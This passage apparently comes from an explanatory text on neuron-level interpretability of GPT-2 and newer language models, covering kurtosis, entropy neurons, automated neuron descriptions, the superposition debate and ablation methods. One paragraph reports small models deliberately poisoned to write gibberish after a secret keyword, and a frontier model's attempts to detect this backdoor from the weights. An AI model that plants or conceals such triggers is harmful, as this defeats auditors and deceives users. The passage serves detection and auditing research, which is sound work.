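Here μ is the mean of the 50,257 numbers and s is their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that lowered 500 logits by the same amount and left the rest unchanged would have a kurtosis of about 98.

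The team found prediction neurons, which raise a related set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower one. Both have high kurtosis, and the skew shows whether a neuron raises or lowers its tokens. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary; one, for example, raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. A neuron that splits the vocabulary exactly in half would have a kurtosis of 1, so the team identifies partition neurons by their large variance instead.

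Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the model, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. All five copies of GPT-2 medium had this pattern. Five Pythia models, which have separate tables for embedding and unembedding, showed largely the same pattern, which suggests that it isn't a side effect of GPT-2 using one table for both.

#### A year neuron from both sides

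A neuron for years described by Gurnee and colleagues shows why both a neuron's inputs and its output matter. Its output vector lowers the logits of years and has little effect on other tokens. From the output vector alone, a researcher might guess that the neuron is active where a year would make no sense, such as after "She poured the".

Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the year neuron would therefore probably conclude that it predicts years, when it actually suppresses them.

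An example with invented numbers shows how a neuron's activation and output vector together change a prediction. After "The treaty was signed in", the next token could be a year or " Paris". Suppose that without the neuron the model would give all years together a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The neuron's activation is 3, its output vector has a z of −2 for every year, and σ is 5. Each year's logit falls by 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2, which multiplies the odds by e^−1.2, or about 0.30. The new odds are 1.2 to 1, and the probability of a year is 55%.

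The neuron therefore makes the model less certain that a year comes next where a year is likely. Since GPT-2 medium also has neurons that raise the same tokens, Gurnee and colleagues propose that several imperfect detectors together produce a well-calibrated estimate. They inferred this from the activations and weights. Changing the neurons together and measuring the effect on calibration would be a stronger test.

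### MLP layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) compares an MLP layer to a table of stored keys and values. A neuron's input vector is the key, its output vector is the value, and its activation measures how well the residual stream matches the key. At every token, each MLP layer in GPT-2 small compares the residual stream with 3,072 keys and returns a sum of the values, weighted by the activations, whereas an ordinary lookup returns one entry.

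Geva and colleagues found that keys in lower layers matched shallow patterns, such as particular words, while those in upper layers matched patterns of meaning. The values, especially in upper layers, favoured tokens likely to come right after the pattern. An ideal case would be a neuron whose key matches "the capital of France" and whose value raises the logit of " Paris". Most neurons are less tidy, because they are polysemantic and because a fact can depend on many of them. The original account also left out that a value can lower the logits of tokens that usually follow its key, as in Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons.

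The layer's output is a sum, so a researcher can calculate how much each neuron contributed to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, do this for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters:

e_j = a_j (w_out,j · d)

Here d is the layer's whole update at one token, scaled to length 1. Apart from any bias, the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the length of the update. Wang and colleagues calculate e_j over many inputs from one domain, such as mathematics problems, and rank a neuron highly only if its average score is large and its scores vary little. A neuron that is very active on a few inputs and inactive on the rest gets a low rank, although it would stand out in a list of top examples. Suppressing the neurons they selected harmed performance in the chosen domain more specifically than suppressing neurons chosen by gradient-based methods, and scoring took about a hundredth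 of the computation. The score does not measure what later layers do with the update.

### Neurons whose effects a token list misses

A neuron can be important even if it has almost no direct effect on any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues noticed neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium because its weights were among the largest in the model, yet the numbers in its z varied less than those of any other neuron. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so the neuron seemed to have a large output but no function.

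They attribute the effect to the normalisation. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding gives almost no weight. This increases σ, which shrinks everything else in the stream. If two tokens differ by 4 in their logits, the more likely one has 98% of their combined probability. Doubling σ roughly halves the gap to 2 and lowers that share to 88%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. The team called this an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

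To test the explanation, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values sharply increased σ and the entropy but left the rank of the correct token mostly unchanged. Neuron 2882 in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.89, and had the opposite effect. GPT-2 small has an even more pronounced pair of this kind.

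Setting a neuron to a fixed value shows what it can do, but not that it normally lowers the model's confidence. In some cases raising the activation lowered the entropy, so the mechanism is probably more complicated. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) later found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters and confirmed that they write in directions the unembedding maps to nearly zero. In the GPT-2 models without normalisation, σ is constant, so neurons cannot lower confidence by changing it.

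Attention heads can also read what a neuron writes. A head that puts all its weight on the marker token at the start of the text is effectively off, because the vector it copies from there is tiny. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, that vector was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors increase a head's attention to the marker:

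score = w_out · (W_Q k_marker)

Here W_Q is the head's query matrix and k_marker is its key at the marker. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. When the team removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. The neuron apparently turns the head off under normal conditions, which a list of promoted tokens would not show.

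Other neurons seem to erase information. Almost all neurons that activate very often have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, with cosines as low as about −0.8. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the layers. When one activates, it reduces the part of the residual stream that activated it. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they could not fully explain, but it resembles a finding by Voita and colleagues that single-token neurons in OPT partly remove the token that triggered them.

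### Separating a neuron's meanings using only its weights

A polysemantic neuron produces a muddled list of tokens. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate the neuron's meanings without running any text through the model. They avoid text partly because the choice of text can bias the result, as it did with BERT. Their method, ROTATE, relies on kurtosis. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B, two open-weight models.

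If a neuron mixes several concepts, a direction close to its weight vector may contain only one of them and have a higher kurtosis. ROTATE searches for a vector v, a rotated copy of the weight vector w, that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(v W_U)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest keeps v close to w, since otherwise the search could find a high-kurtosis direction unrelated to the neuron. After each search, the method masks the tokens that contributed most so that the next search finds a different concept. The team ran 50 searches per weight vector and called the resulting directions vocabulary channels. Together, the channels reconstructed the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

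They tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In the two layers, 71% and 58% of channels passed in Llama, and 46% and 47% passed in Gemma. Between 33% and 49% of sparse autoencoder features passed, but these autoencoders were trained to split up residual stream activations, and the team adapted them to split up weights.

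A random baseline passed in 17% to 25% of cases, so one pass is weak evidence for any single channel. The descriptions also relied on each channel's top examples from 2 million tokens of text, so they can still have the sampling problem that the search for channels avoids. Avrahamy and colleagues did not test ROTATE on GPT-2, although the method also works on GPT-2's simpler type of MLP.

### Language models that read weights

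On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI had released in September. They gave Astra the weights of small networks as plain text and asked what the networks did. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra told apart three image generators of 23,824 weights that drew circles, squares and triangles, though it described the filled shapes as outlines. It also examined the middle layers of three language models with 7.2 million parameters each, named the language each had learned, and identified exactly which attention heads copied earlier text.

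Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these experiments at Britain's Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra named the game for all 12 game-playing networks it received but did no better than chance after the team shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. But each input to these networks stood for one type of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, and a person could see from a simple plot of the input weights where the paddle moved or where the walls of a maze were.

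To find out whether Astra could read more than this layout, the team trained networks on three games of their own. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid dodged bullets from a spaceship. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets and called the game Frogger. Astra was good at finding which inputs mattered but much worse at working out what the network did with them.

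*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found a similar gap with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. Without looking at the weights, one can guess that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs was built for CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. When the researchers changed the order of the ten classes, Claude still found the structure in the outputs, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it had taken the names from the usual order.

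Networks that Astra wrote itself were far easier to read. Its network for the game Breakout used only 815 of 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of those units tracked the ball's direction and four predicted where it would land. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the weights into ordinary code, and each resulting program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. A network trained in the usual way uses nearly all its weights and has no comparable design to recover. The written networks could still be useful for testing interpretability methods, because someone knows in advance what each unit is for.

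The experiments closest to GPT-2 used language models with 190 million parameters. The team trained some of them on poisoned data that made them write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra read the weights of a clean and a poisoned model without running any code. It picked the poisoned one in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison was present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, a result that guessing would match or beat 17% of the time. It never found the keyword or the behaviour. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings, and wrongly took one of these tokens to be the keyword. The gibberish had probably trained those embeddings. When the poison came at the end, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

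Goworek and colleagues did this work in three days, mostly with one to five attempts per task, and the models under test wrote most of the code. Their results are preliminary, but other evidence also suggests that reading weights becomes harder as networks get larger. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457, still far fewer than the 124 million in GPT-2 small.

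#### Editing weights

In Takehi and colleagues' best-known result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, by changing 0.016% of its weights. The model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) compared the original and edited models and found that they differed only in the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19, so Astra had changed what neurons write. Astra used Python and ran the model 50 times, so it did not work from the weights alone.

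According to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the edit cut the share of Qwen's answers that looped or otherwise ran on until they reached the length limit from 93% to 33.1%. It did not teach Qwen mathematics; ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single location to repair. Astra achieved no significant improvement on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped.

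Standard training can fix the same fault. *A Bias in Disguise* describes stopping the loops by adjusting 1,398 weights with nine minutes of gradient descent on one graphics processor. Astra's edit rarely ended the loops when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, though it worked better at the MIT team's limit of about 32,000. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, concludes that language models still lack the precision to repair large models without damaging other abilities.

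## Having a language model describe every neuron, and checking the descriptions

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Someone who spent ten minutes on each, reading the texts that activate it and writing a description, would need about 25 working years. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's newest language model, to write the descriptions and help check them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) presented the method, and OpenAI released a description and a score for every neuron.

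### How GPT-4 writes and scores a description

The procedure begins with short passages that strongly activated the neuron. A program rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, setting negative activations to 0. GPT-4 reads the tokens with these numbers beside them and writes a short description, such as "places in Canada".

GPT-4 then starts afresh with only the description and a new passage. It has no access to the real activations and guesses, for each token, how active a neuron with that description would be. The team called this simulation. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

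score = sum of (a_i − mean of a)(s_i − mean of s) / √[sum of (a_i − mean of a)² × sum of (s_i − mean of s)²]

Here is an invented passage of five tokens:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 1 |
| Ottawa | 8 | 7 |
| yesterday | 1 | 0 |
| morning | 0 | 0 |

The means are 1.8 and 1.6. The numerator is 41.6, and the two sums of squares are 48.8 and 37.2, so the score is 41.6 / √(48.8 × 37.2), or about 0.98. GPT-4 made small mistakes at three tokens, but they barely lower the score because the single peak at "Ottawa" affects it far more.

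Missing a peak lowers the score much more. Suppose the neuron also responds to times of day, and its real activation at "morning" is 8. With the same simulated values, the score drops to 0.56. A description that covers only one of a neuron's meanings can therefore score badly, but only if the other meaning appears in the scoring passages. The team scored descriptions on a mix of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron. A second meaning that is rare and activates the neuron moderately could be missing from both. Researchers face the same sampling problem when they read top examples by hand.

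The score also ignores scale. If GPT-4 had guessed 0.7 for "Ottawa", 0.1 for "left" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation would still be 0.98. A high score therefore means that the description gets the pattern of activity right, but it is little evidence that the description gets the size right.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons well.

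A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description, or that it has one GPT-4 did not find. OpenAI's experiments give some support to both explanations. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them. More capable models also wrote higher-scoring descriptions, and human descriptions were better than GPT-4's. The neurons themselves had not changed, so some of the low scores were due to poor descriptions. But scores also rose when the team trained models with different activation functions, which suggests that some neurons are harder to describe than others. Scores were lower for larger models, and the team suspected that later layers were the reason.

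Even a description with a perfect score would leave out half of what a neuron does, because it covers only what activates the neuron, not its effect. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. That description would fit whether the neuron causes later layers to start the next word with a capital letter or counts sentences. Similarly, describing the year neuron in GPT-2 medium as activating on "places where a year is likely to come next" would omit that it makes years less likely.

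Bills and colleagues also experimented with ablation scoring, which tests whether a description is good enough to substitute for the neuron. It replaces the neuron's real activations with ones simulated from the description and measures how much the model's predictions change. The score therefore reflects the neuron's effects on later layers, although the description still doesn't mention them.

### Testing the best descriptions on new sentences

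In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) used two methods to test the descriptions that GPT-4 had scored most highly.

The observational test treats a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and no others. To test the description "places in Canada", the researchers need sentences with Canadian places and sentences without them. The neuron may stay inactive on a sentence that mentions Winnipeg or activate on one that mentions Chicago, and either result counts against the description. A correlation computed mostly on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can hide both kinds of error, particularly the second, because those passages contain few near misses such as Chicago.

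The other test was causal. If a neuron carries the concept in its description, replacing its activation with one from an unrelated text should change the model's output in a way that fits the concept. Huang and colleagues found high error rates in the observational test and little or no causal effect, even for the best descriptions.

The observational result counts more against the descriptions than the causal one does. Readers usually take a label such as "places in Canada" to mean roughly "all and only" places in Canada, though that is a demanding standard. The descriptions could be right despite the lack of a causal effect, because many of GPT-2 XL's neurons probably overlap in function and swapping one may change nothing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found something similar in newer models. They usually had to change many neurons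 before a model got a fact wrong, yet those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to that fact.

### Describing neurons in newer models

Using GPT-4 to write hundreds of thousands of short neuron descriptions was expensive. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research laboratory, trained a much smaller open-weight model for the task. They scored several candidate descriptions of each neuron by simulation, as OpenAI had, and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. They then described all of the approximately 459,000 neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

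Llama's neurons are of a different type from GPT-2's, and this matters for the later dispute. Each has two input vectors:

a_j = SiLU(x · w_gate,j) × (x · w_up,j)

SiLU is much like GELU and is close to zero for large negative inputs, so the first factor works as a gate. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other dot product is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector from the residual stream. A GELU neuron cannot subtract this much, because its activation never falls below about −0.17. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a gated neuron its poles, and quite different texts may activate each one.

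Better describers still miss what neurons do to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the Llama model. It adds the token "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when the prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since password cracking and the New Testament are unrelated, but its output is the same name in both cases. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues' method does not mention "John".

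### Why researchers blamed superposition

Most researchers had an explanation ready for the poor scores of 2023: because of superposition, many neurons serve several unrelated features, and no short description will fit them. The best-known support for this came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who built networks small enough to understand completely. Their networks squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and try to recover it:

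h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The network keeps only the most important features when features are present most of the time, but when they are rare, it keeps more of them and lets their directions overlap. With two dimensions and five rare features, the directions can form a regular pentagon.

A short calculation shows why rarity matters. In an idealised pentagon with vectors of length 1, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If b is −0.31 and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the network recovers a slightly weak 0.69 for it and exactly zero for the other four. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each with a value of 1, they interfere with each other, and the network computes 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 for both, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the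 network loses both real features and produces a false one. But if each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair coincides in only one in 10,000 inputs, and the network gains more from storing five features than it loses when they coincide.

Elhage and colleagues established that superposition can arise in training and can cause polysemantic neurons. This does not settle whether it does so in GPT-2, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes of polysemanticity. Two features might lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons. A network could also represent features non-linearly, or build its representation from combinations without having distinct features at all.

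Even if every neuron had one meaning, features could still overlap in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons that all write to this stream, which has 768 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata started OpenAI's project on describing neurons and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced the cat-and-car neuron. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and the field had misread the evidence. It replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots into related territory during training, and those offshoots grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a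 phrase that does not contain "iy". Anyone who looked only at the first and last stages would see two unrelated meanings.

Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron need not be related, and features that rarely occur together are the best candidates for sharing. Under recursive generalisation, each meaning should be related to another, even if those at the ends of the chain are far apart. When a network has less room, superposition predicts more packing of unrelated things, while Cammarata expects broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds.

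#### The evidence from image models

He tested this last prediction with InceptionV1, the image classifier from *Zoom In*. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He retrained it with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and now judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had coarser concepts but no arbitrary mixtures.

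This is the best evidence in the essay, because if a shortage of neurons had forced the old network to pack unrelated things together, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. But Cammarata himself judged what counted as interpretable, and a cleaner network with a new architecture is indirect evidence about the old one. However, he also retrained the original design, followed its least interpretable neurons through training, and found them spreading into neighbouring concepts.

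He now believes the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative examples help test the new description, since it could have failed on them. It is less clear how a V shape explains the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also reported.

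Cammarata also rejects the example of superposition in *Zoom In*, a car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. He says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing the car there. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure to be an example. *Zoom In* had only this one, so the original case for superposition in real image models was weak.

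#### The evidence from language models

Cammarata bases his argument about language models on audits, in which he and his colleagues inspect neurons using newer AI tools. Some neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things turned out to respond to related ones. One neuron in a large model responded to words starting with "pr" and also to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes ordinary text look like random letters. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words. Another neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to respond to several unrelated things as well. It was often detecting that "boat" would be the next word, which the team's tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

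These cases show that a neuron can appear to mix topics because the tool is poor, but they also show how much freedom the investigator has. In passages of the essay that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and says polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. With enough ingenuity, someone can find a link between almost any two topics. A discovered link, unlike an invented one, predicts how the neuron will respond to new text, and a count of neurons that someone has judged coherent does not measure that.

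### What the percentages count

Much of the excitement came from comparing newer figures with those from 2023. Cammarata recalls that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". His audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, classified about 90% of neuron poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons were interpretable.

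| Share | Model | What the researchers counted | What a neuron needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A GPT-4 description that scored at least 0.8 |
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A GPT-4 description that scored above 0.7 |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning, in Cammarata's judgement |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

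The 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons. At the 0.7 threshold, the simulated activations account for about half the variance in the real ones. The figure measures how often one automatic procedure, with one describer, predicted activations token by token, though newspapers have described it as the share of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. OpenAI said at the time that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

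The 70% and 1.7% figures are at least for the same model. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about 4 percentage points either way, which cannot explain the gap, but the change of criterion can. In 2026, a neuron that activated strongly only on text about ships would count as having one main meaning. In 2023, the same neuron would have failed if GPT-4 had described it vaguely or wrongly predicted which words in a passage would activate it most. Simulation scores for the 500 neurons would allow a direct comparison, but nobody has published them.

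The 70% figure is for GPT-2's neurons, while the 90% figure is for the poles of Qwen's gated neurons, so they don't measure the same thing. A gated neuron has two poles, one for each sign, whereas GPT-2's neurons have no comparable negative side. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have a single main job at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. Even neurons with a single main job at each pole can have two jobs, one for each sign.

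Cammarata acknowledges some of this in a note to the essay, where he writes that the share depends on how far down one counts weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined small samples more closely, looking only at strong activations, he found about 97% free of arbitrary mixtures. He kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one. The blogger thezvi, who thinks highly of the work, also warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

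### Objections and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic.

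Nanda also worried that descriptions of neurons could be incomplete, since understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't rule out its doing something else. In his deliberately silly example, as the Hindustan Times relates it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A label that fits nearly all of a neuron's strong activations can still omit a rare combination like this, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model is safe.

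The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model: a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts.

The paper makes a more careful claim than the essay. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they focus on a neuron's computational role rather than the topics of the texts that activate it. To find these roles, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then group the cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that had far more causal weight than the others. For instance, one neuron mainly represents Colorado but also has a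 rare tornado mode.

They first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they deleted the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its activations. At least for this model, these results reasonably support Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong activations.

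AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

- Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

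These tests give much better grounds for confidence than the audits, because a wrong description could have failed them. They differ in difficulty, and comparison with random text is an easy one. If a neuron responds only to Swiss towns, the description "places in Europe" would still separate its passages from most random text, but a sentence about Lisbon would show that the description fails Huang and colleagues' standard. The repair test is harder and close to the ablation scoring of 2023, but it covers only strong activations. The record-breaking texts are impressive for a different reason: the descriptions worked on inputs that the researchers had not found in real data.

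#### More neurons per token in larger models

The earlier results on sparsity all came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), extended the deletion test to 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It capped the rise in loss at 2.9% for every model and measured how many neurons each had to keep at each token.

In Gemma 3, Google's family of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The smallest has roughly as many neurons in total as GPT-2 small. The number needed also rose in the other three dense families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

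Tigges and colleagues also found that the figure for Goodfire's model makes it look somewhat better than it is, because they left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough.

The post's title claims more than the test can support, because a model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if every one had a clear meaning. The group has announced a separate study of whether the 90% figure holds. Ranking neurons by activation also ignores the length of their output vectors, so a better selection method might need fewer neurons. Still, the result helps quantify Nanda's worry about completeness. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons had no explanation, a researcher trying to explain one predicted token would have about 8,600 unexplained neurons.

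#### Neurons judged by what they write

Shone and Dunlap came closer to testing superposition itself. A neuron that responds to several topics is a problem for the model only if it writes several unrelated things, so they looked at the concepts that neurons added to the residual stream on particular inputs. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This supports interpreting a neuron's output one prompt at a time. The neuron could still have different uses on different prompts, which is what critics of the 90% figure mean by "polysemantic".

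In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether such neurons are useful. They chose neurons by examining the texts that activate them, their automatic descriptions and their output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

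## Testing what a component causes by changing it

Researchers test whether a component of GPT-2 affects its output by changing the component's activation with a hook, letting the rest of the model run, and comparing the outputs. They need this test because a neuron can be active every time the model completes "The capital of France is" with " Paris", even if the model would give the same answer without it. The neuron might respond to the word "capital" and write a vector that no later layer uses for this prediction, or another neuron might cancel what it writes or write the same thing. Similarly, a head's high attention weight on " France" shows where the head copies information from, but not whether that information affects the answer.

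### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Later layers still need a value in its place, and the result depends on which value the researcher chooses.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This assumes that an activation of 0 carries no information, which is roughly true of a neuron that is usually inactive but false for a head whose output always contains a large constant part. The later layers were trained with that constant present, so removing it can harm the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes an interpretability library, zero ablation is out of distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the model in states that real text does not produce.

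Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a collection of texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that varies from text to text. The method assumes that the average is a neutral value, but a neuron that outputs 0 on half the texts and 8 on the other half has an average of 4, a value it never takes.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one from a run on a different text. The new value is realistic, but it preserves any information the two texts share, so the test covers only the information that differs.

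Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the prompt being studied, 4 on average, and 1 on a second prompt, and that each unit adds 0.5 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Zero ablation lowers the difference by 2.5, mean ablation by 0.5, and resample ablation, using the second prompt, by 2. All three results are correct, but each method replaces the activation with a different value, so a report that a neuron "matters" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the replacement.

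### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, using two prompts that the researcher has chosen to differ in one respect. A typical experiment on GPT-2 small goes like this:

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The capital of France is", and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, "The capital of Italy is".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
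3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at " is", with the saved one.
4. Measure the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Researchers usually put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run, the effect is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. Restoring that one activation recovered half of the difference between the two prompts. An effect of 0 means the swap left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A component that normally pushes towards the wrong answer can have a negative effect. The effects of different components don't have to add up to 1, because one component may work through another.

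Restoring the residual stream at " France" before the first layer always gives an effect of 1, because the two prompts differ only at the country. Restoring it at " is" after the last layer also always gives an effect of 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. Since these results are guaranteed, the experiment is useful for finding the layers in between where the effect moves from one position to the other.

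The corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. The experiment misses components that respond the same way to the original and corrupted prompts. For example, patching a head that only registers that the answer should be a place would have no effect in the Louvre experiment, even if the model could not answer without that head.

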